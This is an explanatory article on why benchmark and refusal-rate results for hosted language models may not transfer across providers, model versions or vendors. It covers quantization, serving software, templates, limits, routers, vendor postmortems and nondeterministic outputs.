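# Whether evaluation results from hosted language models transfer across providers and model versions

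## Hosted endpoints, model names and what a result describes

A language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. To evaluate one, a tester gives it a fixed set of questions or requests, scores the answers and reports a number. Most evaluators send each request over the internet to a company's servers rather than run the model themselves. They see the model's name but not the model or the software around it. People then use the number in papers, purchasing decisions and legal files, where readers take it for a fact about the named model. A result transfers if it still holds when the same requests are sent to another company's servers, a year later, or to the model's successor or a competitor's product.

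### The path of one request

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model refuses to help with fraud. Her script contains several hundred fraudulent requests, an instruction that precedes each one, and a rule for deciding which answers count as refusals. These prompts, test items, software and scoring rules make up the measurement instrument. The script also sets the inference configuration: the temperature (how much chance affects the choice of words), the amount of reasoning before the answer, and the maximum length.

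She controls both, although she often leaves them at their defaults. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, listed the settings four public evaluation libraries use for GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. The instrument can change results a great deal. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) put the same school science questions to the same models in two common prompt styles. Mistral-7B beat Llama-2-7B by 6.6 percentage points in one style and by 29.6 in the other.

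The script sends each request to an endpoint, which is an address together with a model name. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* documents a request format that contains the model name (for instance gpt-6-astra), a list of messages, and optional settings such as a temperature between 0 and 2. The host is the company whose servers run the model. It may or may not be the vendor, the company that trained the model. Training produces the weights, also known as a checkpoint, which are the fixed set of numbers that makes up a particular model. Some vendors keep their weights private, while others publish them, which lets many hosts serve the same open-weight model. The serving stack is everything else between request and answer: the hardware, the numerical precision of the arithmetic, the template that turns a list of messages into one text, the length limits and the safety filters.

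Sometimes a router passes each request to one of several hosts of the named model. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* explains that, by default, the OpenRouter service favours hosts without a significant outage in the last 30 seconds and picks among the cheapest of them, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. A host that charges $1 per million tokens (word pieces) is therefore nine times as likely to receive the request first as one that charges $3. If the first host fails, the router sends the request to another. A single host may also run several endpoints for one model, as DeepInfra does with an ordinary and a "turbo" endpoint for DeepSeek R1. By default, a host that does not support some setting can still receive the request and ignore the setting. The evaluator can switch this behaviour off. If she does not, her refusal rate may be an average over several services, some of which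 ignored her temperature setting.

In OpenAI's format, a response includes the time, the model name, the number of tokens and a reason for stopping, along with the answer. "Stop" means that the model finished, "length" that it reached the token limit, and "content_filter" that a filter withheld content. The "content_filter" value matters for a refusal test, because a rule that counts every empty answer as a refusal would wrongly attribute the filter's omissions to the model. The response has no field for the hardware or the numerical precision. It can also include a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration behind the endpoint, but OpenAI now marks that field as deprecated.

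### What a model name refers to

Vendors use two kinds of model names. A snapshot name, which usually includes a date, is meant to stay with one set of weights, while an alias can be switched to new weights by the vendor. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* page lists the alias gpt-4.1 and the snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, and recommends snapshots for consistent behaviour. Google offers "latest" names for its Gemini models and switches them to the new model at every release, with two weeks' notice by email.

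The form of a model name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, whereas the similarly named claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. Names of open-weight models can also be aliases. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of human ratings of chatbots, classes 23 names as aliases, including those of the open Vicuna models, because the developers upgraded the models without renaming them. A host can also change the model behind a name. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, reports that Together AI's endpoint for DeepSeek-V3 served the later V3-0324 weights from March 2025. Together AI later retired the endpoint.

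A true snapshot fixes only the model's weights. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model ID, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, occasionally with minor differences in behaviour. A result can therefore go out of date in two ways under an unchanged name. In a serving change, the same weights run in a different serving stack. In a model replacement, the name comes to refer to other weights, or the vendor retires the model in favour of a successor. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, makes nearly the same distinction, using the terms "version drift" and "product drift".

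### The service as the thing measured

"An identifier addresses a service, not an artefact," writes Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, give the idea a formal shape. They define a hosted open-weight model as a service object with eight components:

S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t)

| Symbol | Meaning | How it can affect a score |
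|---|---|---|
| v | Model variant or checkpoint label | Different weights may answer |
| p | Provider, here the host | Each host builds its own serving stack |
| π | Protocol surface: the request formats and features that work | The endpoint may reject or ignore a setting or a tool |
| W | Effective context policy: how much text fits | Long test items fail or lose their ending |
| C | Price schedule | A router that looks for low prices sends requests elsewhere |
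| L | Distribution of latency and throughput | Slow answers run into the script's time limit |
| R | Reliability, and how well a client can recover from errors | Failed requests count as wrong answers or go missing |
| t | Time of measurement | Any of the other seven may have changed |

Price and speed have little bearing on what a model writes in a single answer, but they matter for a score, which adds up hundreds of requests. Li and colleagues found that some hosts reported success and returned an empty body when a request had failed. In the fraud test, a carelessly written scoring rule would count the empty reply as a refusal.

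The first component, v, is only a label. A host may serve the advertised weights at reduced numerical precision (quantization), fine-tune them, add safety layers or rewrite prompts, all under the same name. Li and colleagues therefore separate claims by the evidence they need. A claim about a checkpoint requires evidence about the exact released weights. A claim about a variant concerns a named release, such as a "thinking" version. A claim about a family pools related variants and is suitable only for summaries. Most published scores are presented as if they described a checkpoint, but they identify the model only by a variant's name.

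The tuple was designed for comparing services and omits the evaluator's own choices. Joshi covers these by proposing that every behavioural claim about a hosted model be tied to the identifier tested, the period of testing, the measurement instrument and the inference configuration. His list has no separate entry for the host, so an evaluator needs both. A full statement of the fraud result would therefore give the refusal rate along with the prompts, scoring rule, settings, endpoint, host and week of testing.

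### Four kinds of transfer

The nearest case is the same weights at another host. Here p changes, and π, W, C, L and R may change with it, while v is supposed to stay the same. A model can have many hosts. Li and colleagues counted 23 that offered DeepSeek-V3.1 among the 29 that the AI Ping service listed in late 2025, though their count pools that model with a later variant, V3.1-Terminus. Private weights can have several hosts too. Amazon's Bedrock service and Google Cloud both offer Claude models, each under its own IDs. With open weights, the evaluator can also serve a copy herself under recorded settings and compare the hosts with this reference deployment.

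A second case is when the same model name is evaluated on the same host at different times. If the name refers to a fixed snapshot, only a change in how the model is served should be able to change the result. If the name is an alias, replacing the model can also change the result, and the two causes look the same to an outside evaluator.

Hosted models often become unavailable under their old names. Facchini audited four models in September 2025. A year later, the vendors had retired two and withdrawn a third from the access path used in the audit, so only one could be rerun under its old name. When the old name is gone, a result can only be transferred to a successor from the same vendor, which the vendor usually names. For example, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists December 1, 2026 as the shutdown date for the image model gpt-image-1.5 and gpt-image-2 as the recommended replacement. The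 successor has new weights, so any results that carry over do so because the vendor trained both models in similar ways.

The largest change is to a different vendor's model, where only the instrument and, as far as the new endpoint permits, the configuration need stay the same. A result that still holds after this change describes more than one product. Facchini distinguishes properties of one specific model, such as a particular flaw, from properties of a whole class of models, which may include a bias if vendors train on similar data.

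### Four kinds of claim

Whether a result transfers also depends on which claim someone draws from it, because one claim can hold for another provider or model version while another fails. The claim may be about a direction (the instruction makes the model refuse more often), a size (it raises the refusal rate by 16 percentage points), a ranking (model A refuses more often than model B) or a threshold (model A refuses at least 95% of fraudulent requests).

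The figures below are invented. Suppose each rate is based on enough requests to rule out chance effects, and the evaluator set an equivalence margin of three points in advance, so sizes that differ by up to three points count as the same. The threshold applies to A, or the model used in its place, when run with the instruction.

| Run | A with instruction | A without | B with instruction | Direction | Size | Ranking | Threshold |
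|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 80% | 91% | More refusals | 16 points | A above B | Passed |
| Another host | 94% | 79% | 90% | Holds | Holds (15) | Holds | Fails |
| Same names, a year later | 96% | 81% | 97% | Holds | Holds (15) | Fails | Holds |
| Successor to A | 97% | 93% | 91% | Holds | Fails (4) | Holds | Holds |
| Another vendor's model in place of A | 96% | 98% | 91% | Fails | Fails (−2) | Holds | Holds |

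At the other host, A's score barely changes, but A no longer meets the standard because it started only one point above the threshold. A year later, A performs as well as before but has lost its lead because B changed. A's successor refuses more often than A did, and the instruction has lost most of its effect because the new model already does most of what it asks without it.

Some of this can be worked out without a second test. If the size of an effect transfers, meaning it stays within a margin m of its old value, and the original effect was larger than m, its direction transfers too. If a model's refusal rate stays within m of its old value, a pass is certain to hold only if the old rate cleared the threshold by more than m. For a ranking to be certain to hold, the gap between the two models has to exceed 2m, because both can move. Here the gap is five points and 2m is six, so the order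 could have flipped even if both models had stayed within the margin. A finding that the rate "did not change" is therefore not enough to show that a ranking or a pass still holds.

Real results show the same distinction. Facchini had language models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the exercise over 13 months. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs, but in the one model still available under its 2025 name, the premium shrank to about four fifths of its original size. A report citing the original figure would therefore be out of date a year later, though its claim about the direction would still hold. This evidence comes from a single task, so it doesn't show that directions generally last.

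### Who relies on transfer

Researchers rely on results transferring whenever they compare a new score with one from someone else's paper. They may have no alternative. Biderman and colleagues cite the developers of the first Llama model, who had to copy the scores of two competitors, PaLM and Chinchilla, from technical reports because outsiders could not run either model. For such a comparison to hold, the models' ranking usually has to transfer across a change in evaluation setup as well.

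Deployers, the organisations that build a model into a product or a decision, rely on transfer whenever they test at one endpoint and operate at another. Switching hosts can save them money. Li and colleagues calculated that routing about 1.5 million requests to the open model Qwen3-32B among hosts would have cost 37.8% less than the official price. They note that this does not show the cheaper answers were equally good. Several of these researchers belong to the team behind AI Ping, which does such routing. A deployer with a safety requirement generally needs a threshold to transfer, and the table shows that a small change can be enough to prevent this.

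The law can let auditors and regulators treat an earlier result as if it still described the model in use. New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the result serves as evidence for up to a year. Facchini describes such a result as "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object", and found that vendors promise between zero and six months' notice before they change or retire a model. An employer can therefore hold a valid audit of a model that the vendor has since changed or retired, even if the employer changed nothing.

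## What can differ behind the same model name

Two companies that serve the same weights can return different answers to the same prompt, and so can one company at different times. The differences can come from the arithmetic used to run the model, the software that prepares requests and processes responses, the settings and limits, or the instructions and filters a host adds. Nearly all of these can vary both between hosts and over time, since a host can adopt another host's practices at any moment.

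### Rounded weights

Vendors commonly publish weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantization stores them with fewer bits, which saves memory and usually speeds up token generation. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides the weights into groups, often of 128. It stores a scale for each group and rounds every weight to the nearest permitted whole-number multiple of that scale. A typical 4-bit version permits multiples from −7 to 7, and a 3-bit version permits multiples from −3 to 3.

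The example below uses invented figures for a group of only four weights. The largest has a magnitude of 0.70, so the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10 at 4 bits and 0.70 / 3 ≈ 0.23 at 3 bits. The model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the products.

| Input | Original weight | 4-bit weight | 3-bit weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 2 | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.23 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
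| 1 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Sum of products | −0.33 | −0.20 | −0.70 |

A model computes many such sums, and the last ones determine the probability of each possible next token, so a small error can change the text wherever two tokens are almost equally likely. One large weight also makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the group above contained a weight of 2.10, the 4-bit scale would rise to 0.30, and both −0.13 and 0.07 would round to zero. More elaborate methods reduce these errors. GPTQ chooses rounded values that keep each layer's output close to the original, and AWQ protects the weights that matter most for typical inputs.

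The label "4-bit" is a poor guide to quality unless the host also names the quantization method. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, tested the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B on six reasoning benchmarks. It averaged 72.5% at 16 bits, 61.2% at 4 bits with round-to-nearest and 73.2% at 4 bits with AWQ. On the AIME25 competition problems, round-to-nearest lowered the score from 76.7% to 50.0%, but the test has only 30 questions, and the difference is eight of them. The round-to-nearest version scored slightly higher than the original on three general benchmarks, so a host that tests only with general questions could easily miss the loss.

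### Longer reasoning and different mistakes

Quantization can also make a reasoning model write more before it answers. Lian and colleagues measure this with a token inflation ratio:

inflation = (L_q − L_0) / L_0 × 100%

Here L_0 is the average number of reasoning tokens from the 16-bit model and L_q the average from the quantized one. For Qwen3-4B, the average inflation over the six benchmarks ranged from 4.7% to 42.5% at 4 bits, depending on the method, and from 24.5% to 292.1% at 3 bits. The larger Qwen3-30B was less sensitive, with inflation of 19.0% to 60.1% at 3 bits. Longer reasoning can cancel the gain in speed. Qwen3-4B completed one benchmark in 285 seconds at 16 bits and 292 seconds at 4 bits, even though the 4-bit software produced each token faster.

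In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined how the extra reasoning relates to wrong answers. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 500 mathematics problems. When the model was quantized to 3 bits with AWQ, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0% and its average reasoning length grew from about 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. They then classified the errors using GPT-5, whose labels had matched human labels more than 95% of the time. The reasoning contained the correct solution but the final answer did not in 19 of the original model's 72 errors and 139 of the 3-bit model's 265 errors.

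The two versions' probabilities differed most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning, and least at mathematical symbols. When Lotfi and colleagues made 50 such words less likely, errors of this kind fell by up to 58%, so the extra reasoning probably causes some of the wrong answers. These large effects came from compressing a small model aggressively. With 4-bit weights, or with 8 bits throughout, accuracy and length stayed close to the original model's.

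Lower precision can change the kinds of mistakes a model makes even when its score barely changes. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of tool use in Polish, a 7-billion-parameter model failed 21 of 25 arithmetic tasks at 4 bits and 20 at 3 bits. Arithmetic mistakes accounted for 13 of the failures at 4 bits but only four at 3 bits, where 11 were what the study calls "tool fixation". Another model in the study, PLLuM, made mostly arithmetic mistakes at every precision, so one model's pattern doesn't predict another's. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models repeat their reasoning in a loop more often at 2 bits, sometimes before giving an answer and sometimes after.

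Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu (2026), in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, classified 30,000 answers from five models. No model lost more than 3.1 percentage points of accuracy on any benchmark when quantized. But in the smallest model, the share of wrong answers that skipped necessary steps rose from 44% to 78% at 4 bits, while the share that began with one early slip fell from 15.8% to almost none. The first change is better supported, because a second language model that repeated part of the classification agreed on 81% of the skipped-step labels and none of the 36 early-slip labels. A description of how a model fails is therefore likely to transfer less well than its accuracy score.

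### Caches and kernels

As a model writes, it keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Hosts can store this cache in FP8, an 8-bit format, to fit twice as much text into the same memory. vLLM's *Kimi K2.5*, a recipe for serving that model with the open-source vLLM engine, reports 27% more throughput with an FP8 cache and no change on GSM8K, a test of short school math problems.

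Luv Verma argues in *What Broke & Why* (2026) that FP8 does more harm in the cache than in the weights. Rounding the weights introduces one fixed error. The model reads the cache again for every new token, so errors can accumulate as the text grows. The measurements disagree about how much this matters:

- In *SplitZip* (2026), an FP8 cache lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 43.6% to 42.1% on a test with long inputs and from 50.0% to 35.7% on hard programming problems. The second pair of percentages matches 7 and 5 correct answers out of 14, or multiples of these, so the sample may have been small.
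- In *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026), an FP8 cache moved no task score beyond the usual variation between runs. Only a quarter of that model's 64 layers use such a cache. Its predictions of long texts did become slightly worse, and in a 4-bit version better-chosen scales recovered most of that loss.

The harm seems to depend on the model, the scales and the length of the text, so a test with short texts, such as GSM8K, is poorly suited to finding it.

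A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. Different kernels add numbers in different orders, which slightly affects the result because computers round after each addition. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* lists the number of requests processed together, the number of GPUs and the GPU version among the things that can change an answer. Some of these vary from minute to minute, so identical requests to one host can also receive different answers.

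*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five inference engines, the programs that run a model, with a reference implementation, keeping the weights, prompts, settings and hardware the same. One source of difference was prefix caching, which reuses stored results for the beginning of a prompt. Switching it off raised one model's score on the 198-question GPQA-Diamond benchmark by 3.5 points in the engine Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 points in llama.cpp. No numerical optimisation consistently raised or lowered scores. The largest gap between engines was 16.6 points, for a reasoning model on GSM8K, and much of it came from default settings and one extra token in the prompt.

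### Templates and parsers

Ollama inserted an extra beginning-of-text token although Pape and colleagues had already applied the model's chat template. Removing the token raised GSM8K accuracy by 7.4 points for the reasoning model and by 8.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template has no such token. A template fault can therefore change the ranking of two models on the same host.

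vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a more severe case. An engineer ran Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, through a test of tool calls, which are structured requests for a program to do something such as search the web. Moonshot's own service completed about 1,300 valid calls. The engineer's copy completed 218, for three reasons:

1. vLLM dropped a setting that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text.
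2. vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt.
3. vLLM's parser, which extracts tool calls from the generated text, discarded calls whose identifiers departed slightly from the official format.

After fixes to the template, the count rose to about 1,000. The remaining gap came partly from software that Moonshot runs around its model. Its service rewrites old tool-call identifiers before the model sees them, and a component called the "Enforcer" blocks calls to tools that the request did not offer. An evaluator who compares an independent host with the vendor's service may therefore be measuring the effects of this software.

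Templates also change over time. The host FriendliAI (2025) reproduces a changelog for Kimi K2 that lists three updates in July and August 2025. They changed the template, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the default system prompt under the same model name. *The Benchmark Gap*, by Fireworks AI, another host, says that a published template may differ from the one behind the vendor's own service. Newer templates can be harder to copy. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the template for Kimi K3 is a Python program, and the host must separate the model's output into reasoning, answer and tool calls. If the host's parser splits the output in the wrong place, the scoring script may find an empty answer or treat part of the reasoning as the answer.

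In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) sent corresponding requests that included tools to four serving programs. Ollama rejected the requests for Phi-3 and Gemma-3, while llama.cpp accepted them with the same weights. By default, vLLM refused all such requests, and SGLang accepted them but returned the tool call as ordinary text. The test software saved Ollama's rejections as ordinary assistant messages, so a simple analysis would have scored both models at 0% even though neither had run.

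The request format can also matter. *LLM-Rosetta* (2026) shows that vendors' interfaces represent messages, tools and reasoning differently, so a service that offers one format for many models has to translate between them. Epoch AI cites a claim by the vendor MiniMax that its model scores 23 points higher on a customer-service benchmark through MiniMax's own format than through the widely used OpenAI format.

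### Output and context limits

An answer that reaches the token limit stops wherever it happens to be. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, varied only this limit while Qwen3-8B answered the 1,319 questions of GSM8K:

| Output limit (tokens) | Answers cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

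When Verma turned on the model's reasoning and set the token limit to 256, the reasoning used all 256 tokens and accuracy was 8.4%. He recommends reporting the share of answers that hit the limit and raising the limit until that share is close to zero.

An evaluator may be unable to raise the output token limit on a hosted endpoint. Epoch AI found hosts that cut answers off below their advertised limit, even when the request asked for more. Others had limits too low for the test; gpt-oss-120b, for example, needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA-Diamond. A limit can also magnify the effect of quantization. Lian and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B used an average of 21,307 reasoning tokens on AIME25 at 16 bits and 30,924 when quantized to 3 bits with AWQ. A host with a limit of 32,000 tokens would cut off far more answers from the quantized version, in addition to any reasoning errors.

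The context window limits the combined length of the request and the answer. If a host offers a smaller window, it may reject long test items or drop part of their text. Rejection produces an error, but dropped text is harder to notice because the model still answers, though it does worse on questions about the missing part. Published limits are not always reliable, and Li and colleagues used an endpoint's observed behaviour wherever it differed from the published limit.

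### Sampling settings and reasoning effort

If a request leaves out a setting, the host supplies a default. Ollama, for example, applies a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. Mathematical reasoning has to repeat numbers and symbols, so the penalty interferes with it. In the study by Pape and colleagues, turning it off raised the reasoning model's GSM8K accuracy by 11.7 points, while Llama 3.1 8B gained only 1.7.

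Setting every value explicitly helps only if the host uses those values, and some hosts impose their own. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that users of the company's K2 Thinking model reported odd benchmark scores, and that the company traced many of them to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. (A top-p of 0.95 limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability.) Other hosts may still accept a temperature of 0, so the same script can run under different settings on different hosts.

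Reasoning effort can also differ, because its levels have no common unit. One interface may accept "low", "medium" or "high" and another a token budget, so software connecting them has to convert between the two. Epoch AI found that OpenRouter did not pass the correct effort level for gpt-oss-120b to Amazon Bedrock, and the model performed the same at all three levels. Checking whether the number of reasoning tokens rises with the requested effort can help catch such errors. A vendor or host can also change the default level, which affects only evaluators who did not set one.

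### Filters, hidden prompts, routers and aliases

A safety filter is often a separate classifier that inspects the request, the answer or both. If a host adds a filter or makes it stricter, the refusal rate rises even though the model is the same. Typical signs are empty replies, identical refusal texts and answers that stop mid-sentence. But a changed refusal rate does not prove that a filter changed. Pape and colleagues found that the success rate of attempts to bypass one model's safety training varied by 8.9 points between engines, with no hosted filter involved.

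A hidden system prompt is a standing instruction that the host or the model's template places before the evaluator's text. It can change the tone, length or caution of every answer. If the host counts the hidden prompt's tokens, the reported length of a very short request will be noticeably higher than the evaluator's text can explain.

A single result obtained through a router can combine all of these differences. Social scientists who want reproducible text classifications are often advised to use open weights and a temperature of 0. Higton, Tucker and Barrie show in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* that this advice is insufficient when a router chooses the host. Pape and colleagues recommend recording the host chosen for each request and whether the router retried it elsewhere.

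When a vendor points an alias at new weights, the model's knowledge, style, answer length and refusals tend to change together. A serving fault can also affect many answers, but it does not give the old model knowledge of events after its training data ended. A correct answer about such an event is therefore a strong sign of new weights, provided that the endpoint has no access to web search.

### Anthropic's serving bugs of August and September 2025

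Anthropic serves its Claude models through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, using three kinds of chips. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company describes three bugs that overlapped in time.

The first began on August 5, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for a future context window of one million tokens. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests sent many more to the wrong servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky", so later messages in a conversation were likely to reach the same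 wrong server. The share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished rolling out the fix on September 18.

The second bug began on August 25 with a faulty configuration of Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained obvious errors. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

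The third bug affected the step that picks out the most likely tokens before choosing one of them. Parts of the calculation ran at different precisions and could give different results for which token was most likely, and sometimes that token was dropped. Anthropic had worked around a version of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the top tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain models and numbers of simultaneous requests. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and thought it likely for some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It then switched to an exact method. Neither this bug nor the token corruption affected Bedrock or Vertex AI. Anthropic reported the share of requests affected only for the routing error.

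All three were serving faults and could worsen the answers to ordinary API requests. The company said its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). A test may also include too few affected requests to reveal a fault. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a test of 500 requests would contain about four affected answers. Even if all four changed from right to wrong, the score would fall by only 0.8 points, which is easy to mistake for noise.

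Anthropic also did not run evaluations continuously on its production systems, where the routing error occurred. Privacy rules kept its engineers from reading most of the affected conversations, and users of different platforms reported different symptoms. On September 9 the company's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), described two issues as resolved, and three days later it added that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

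### The Claude Code changes of March and April 2026

On April 23, 2026, Anthropic published a second postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Users had again complained of worse answers, but this time the API and the systems that run the models were unaffected. The causes were in Claude Code, which assembles requests, sends them to a model and acts on the replies. They also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

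| Change | In effect | Models | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Old reasoning removed after an hour of inactivity | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | A bug removed it at every later turn, so the tool became forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to write briefly added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | The quality of code fell |

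Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower performance at medium effort, along with much shorter waiting times. The company accepted that tradeoff and later called it a mistake. The bug that removed old reasoning passed code reviews and automated tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

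The instruction to write briefly set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and, usually, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no visible loss. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

In March 2026, a benchmark that sent its own complete requests to the API would have been unaffected, while the same tasks run through Claude Code could have produced a lower score. In August 2025, both methods could have been affected. To locate such a fault, an evaluator can save a full request from the product, including its system prompt and settings, and compare it with an older one. If the requests differ, the product has changed. If an identical request sent directly to the API now gives worse answers over many trials, the cause is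 in the serving stack or the weights.

When an evaluation runs through a product such as Claude Code, the results depend on the product as well as the model. The product can affect them substantially even when nothing is broken. Epoch AI found that switching the software around the model changed scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

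### Causes, symptoms and checks

Several causes can produce the same symptom, so a check in this table narrows the search but seldom proves the cause on its own. "Both" means the cause can create differences between hosts and over time.

| Cause | Where it acts | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized weights | Both | Longer reasoning, lower scores on hard problems, different kinds of mistakes | Ask for the precision and method; compare accuracy and token counts on hard tasks |
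| Low-precision cache | Both | Worse results on long texts, little change on short ones | Compare a short test with one that needs long answers |
| Kernels, hardware or engine | Both | Different wording; small score changes in either direction | Repeat the test; ask for the engine and version |
| Chat template | Both | Ignored instructions, stray markers, plain text in place of tool calls | With open weights, build the prompt separately and send it as raw text |
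| Tool-call or reasoning parser | Both | Missing tool calls, empty answers, reasoning inside the answer | Save raw replies and error codes; read the failures |
| Output limit | Both | Answers end early | Count the answers that stopped because of length |
| Context limit | Both | Errors on long items, or wrong answers about part of the text | Put a known fact at the start, middle and end of a long request |
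| Sampling defaults or ignored settings | Both | More repetition or more varied answers than expected | Set every value; test whether extreme values change the output |
| Reasoning-effort mapping | Both | The same score and length at every level, or a sudden change in length | Compare reasoning tokens at low and high effort |
| Safety filter | Both | Empty replies, identical refusals, answers cut off in mid-sentence | Count the stop reasons; separate filtered replies from refusals |
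| Hidden system prompt | Both | A change in tone, length or caution across many tasks | Compare the reported length of a very short request with its expected length |
| Router choice | Both, even within one run | A mixture of good and bad answers under one name | Record the host for each request, then fix one host and turn off fallbacks |
| Alias pointed at new weights | Mainly over time; also between hosts that switch on different dates | New knowledge, style and refusals on the same date | Read the vendor's and host's change notices; ask about recent events with web search off |
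| Surrounding product | Over time and between products | Worse results in the product but not through the API | Save the product's full request and send it directly to the API |

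## Telling a real difference from run-to-run variation

A lower score at a second host or in a later month may not have any of these causes. Scores vary from run to run even at an unchanged endpoint, and an evaluator needs to know how much before looking for a cause.

### Why answers vary at temperature 0

At ordinary temperatures the variation is deliberate, because the model draws each token at random according to its probability. At temperature 0 it should always take the most likely token, so the same request should produce the same text, but rounding prevents this. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000; adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. The sum depends on the order of addition, and even a small error can change the next token.

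The answer an evaluator gets from a hosted model depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The server combines requests from many users into a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added, which can change the result. With a large batch, each of the chip's cores can add up a whole row of numbers by itself, but with a small one that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the parts. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, showed that the earlier common explanation, that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong, because a server that processes exactly the same batch twice gives exactly the same results.

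The company requested 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from the open model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0. It received 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After a split like this, the model continues from different text, so the answers tend to differ more as they go on.

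The remedy was to use batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 answers were identical. However, they are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the normal kernels, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the inference engines vLLM and SGLang have both adopted the approach, but one request that needs a deterministic answer can cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the faster kernels and controls the shape of each batch instead, which gives 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference.

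In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026), Suzuki tested batch invariance on a single server. He sent 70 prompts to the open model Gemma 4 31B five times each, from eight senders at once. Without batch invariance, the text varied on 58 prompts and the verdict on five. With it, all 350 outputs were identical and the run took 18% longer. The guarantee did not extend to other hardware. When Suzuki moved his system to another GPU model, 30 of 650 verdicts changed on identical prompts, so two hosts could each be perfectly repeatable and still disagree.

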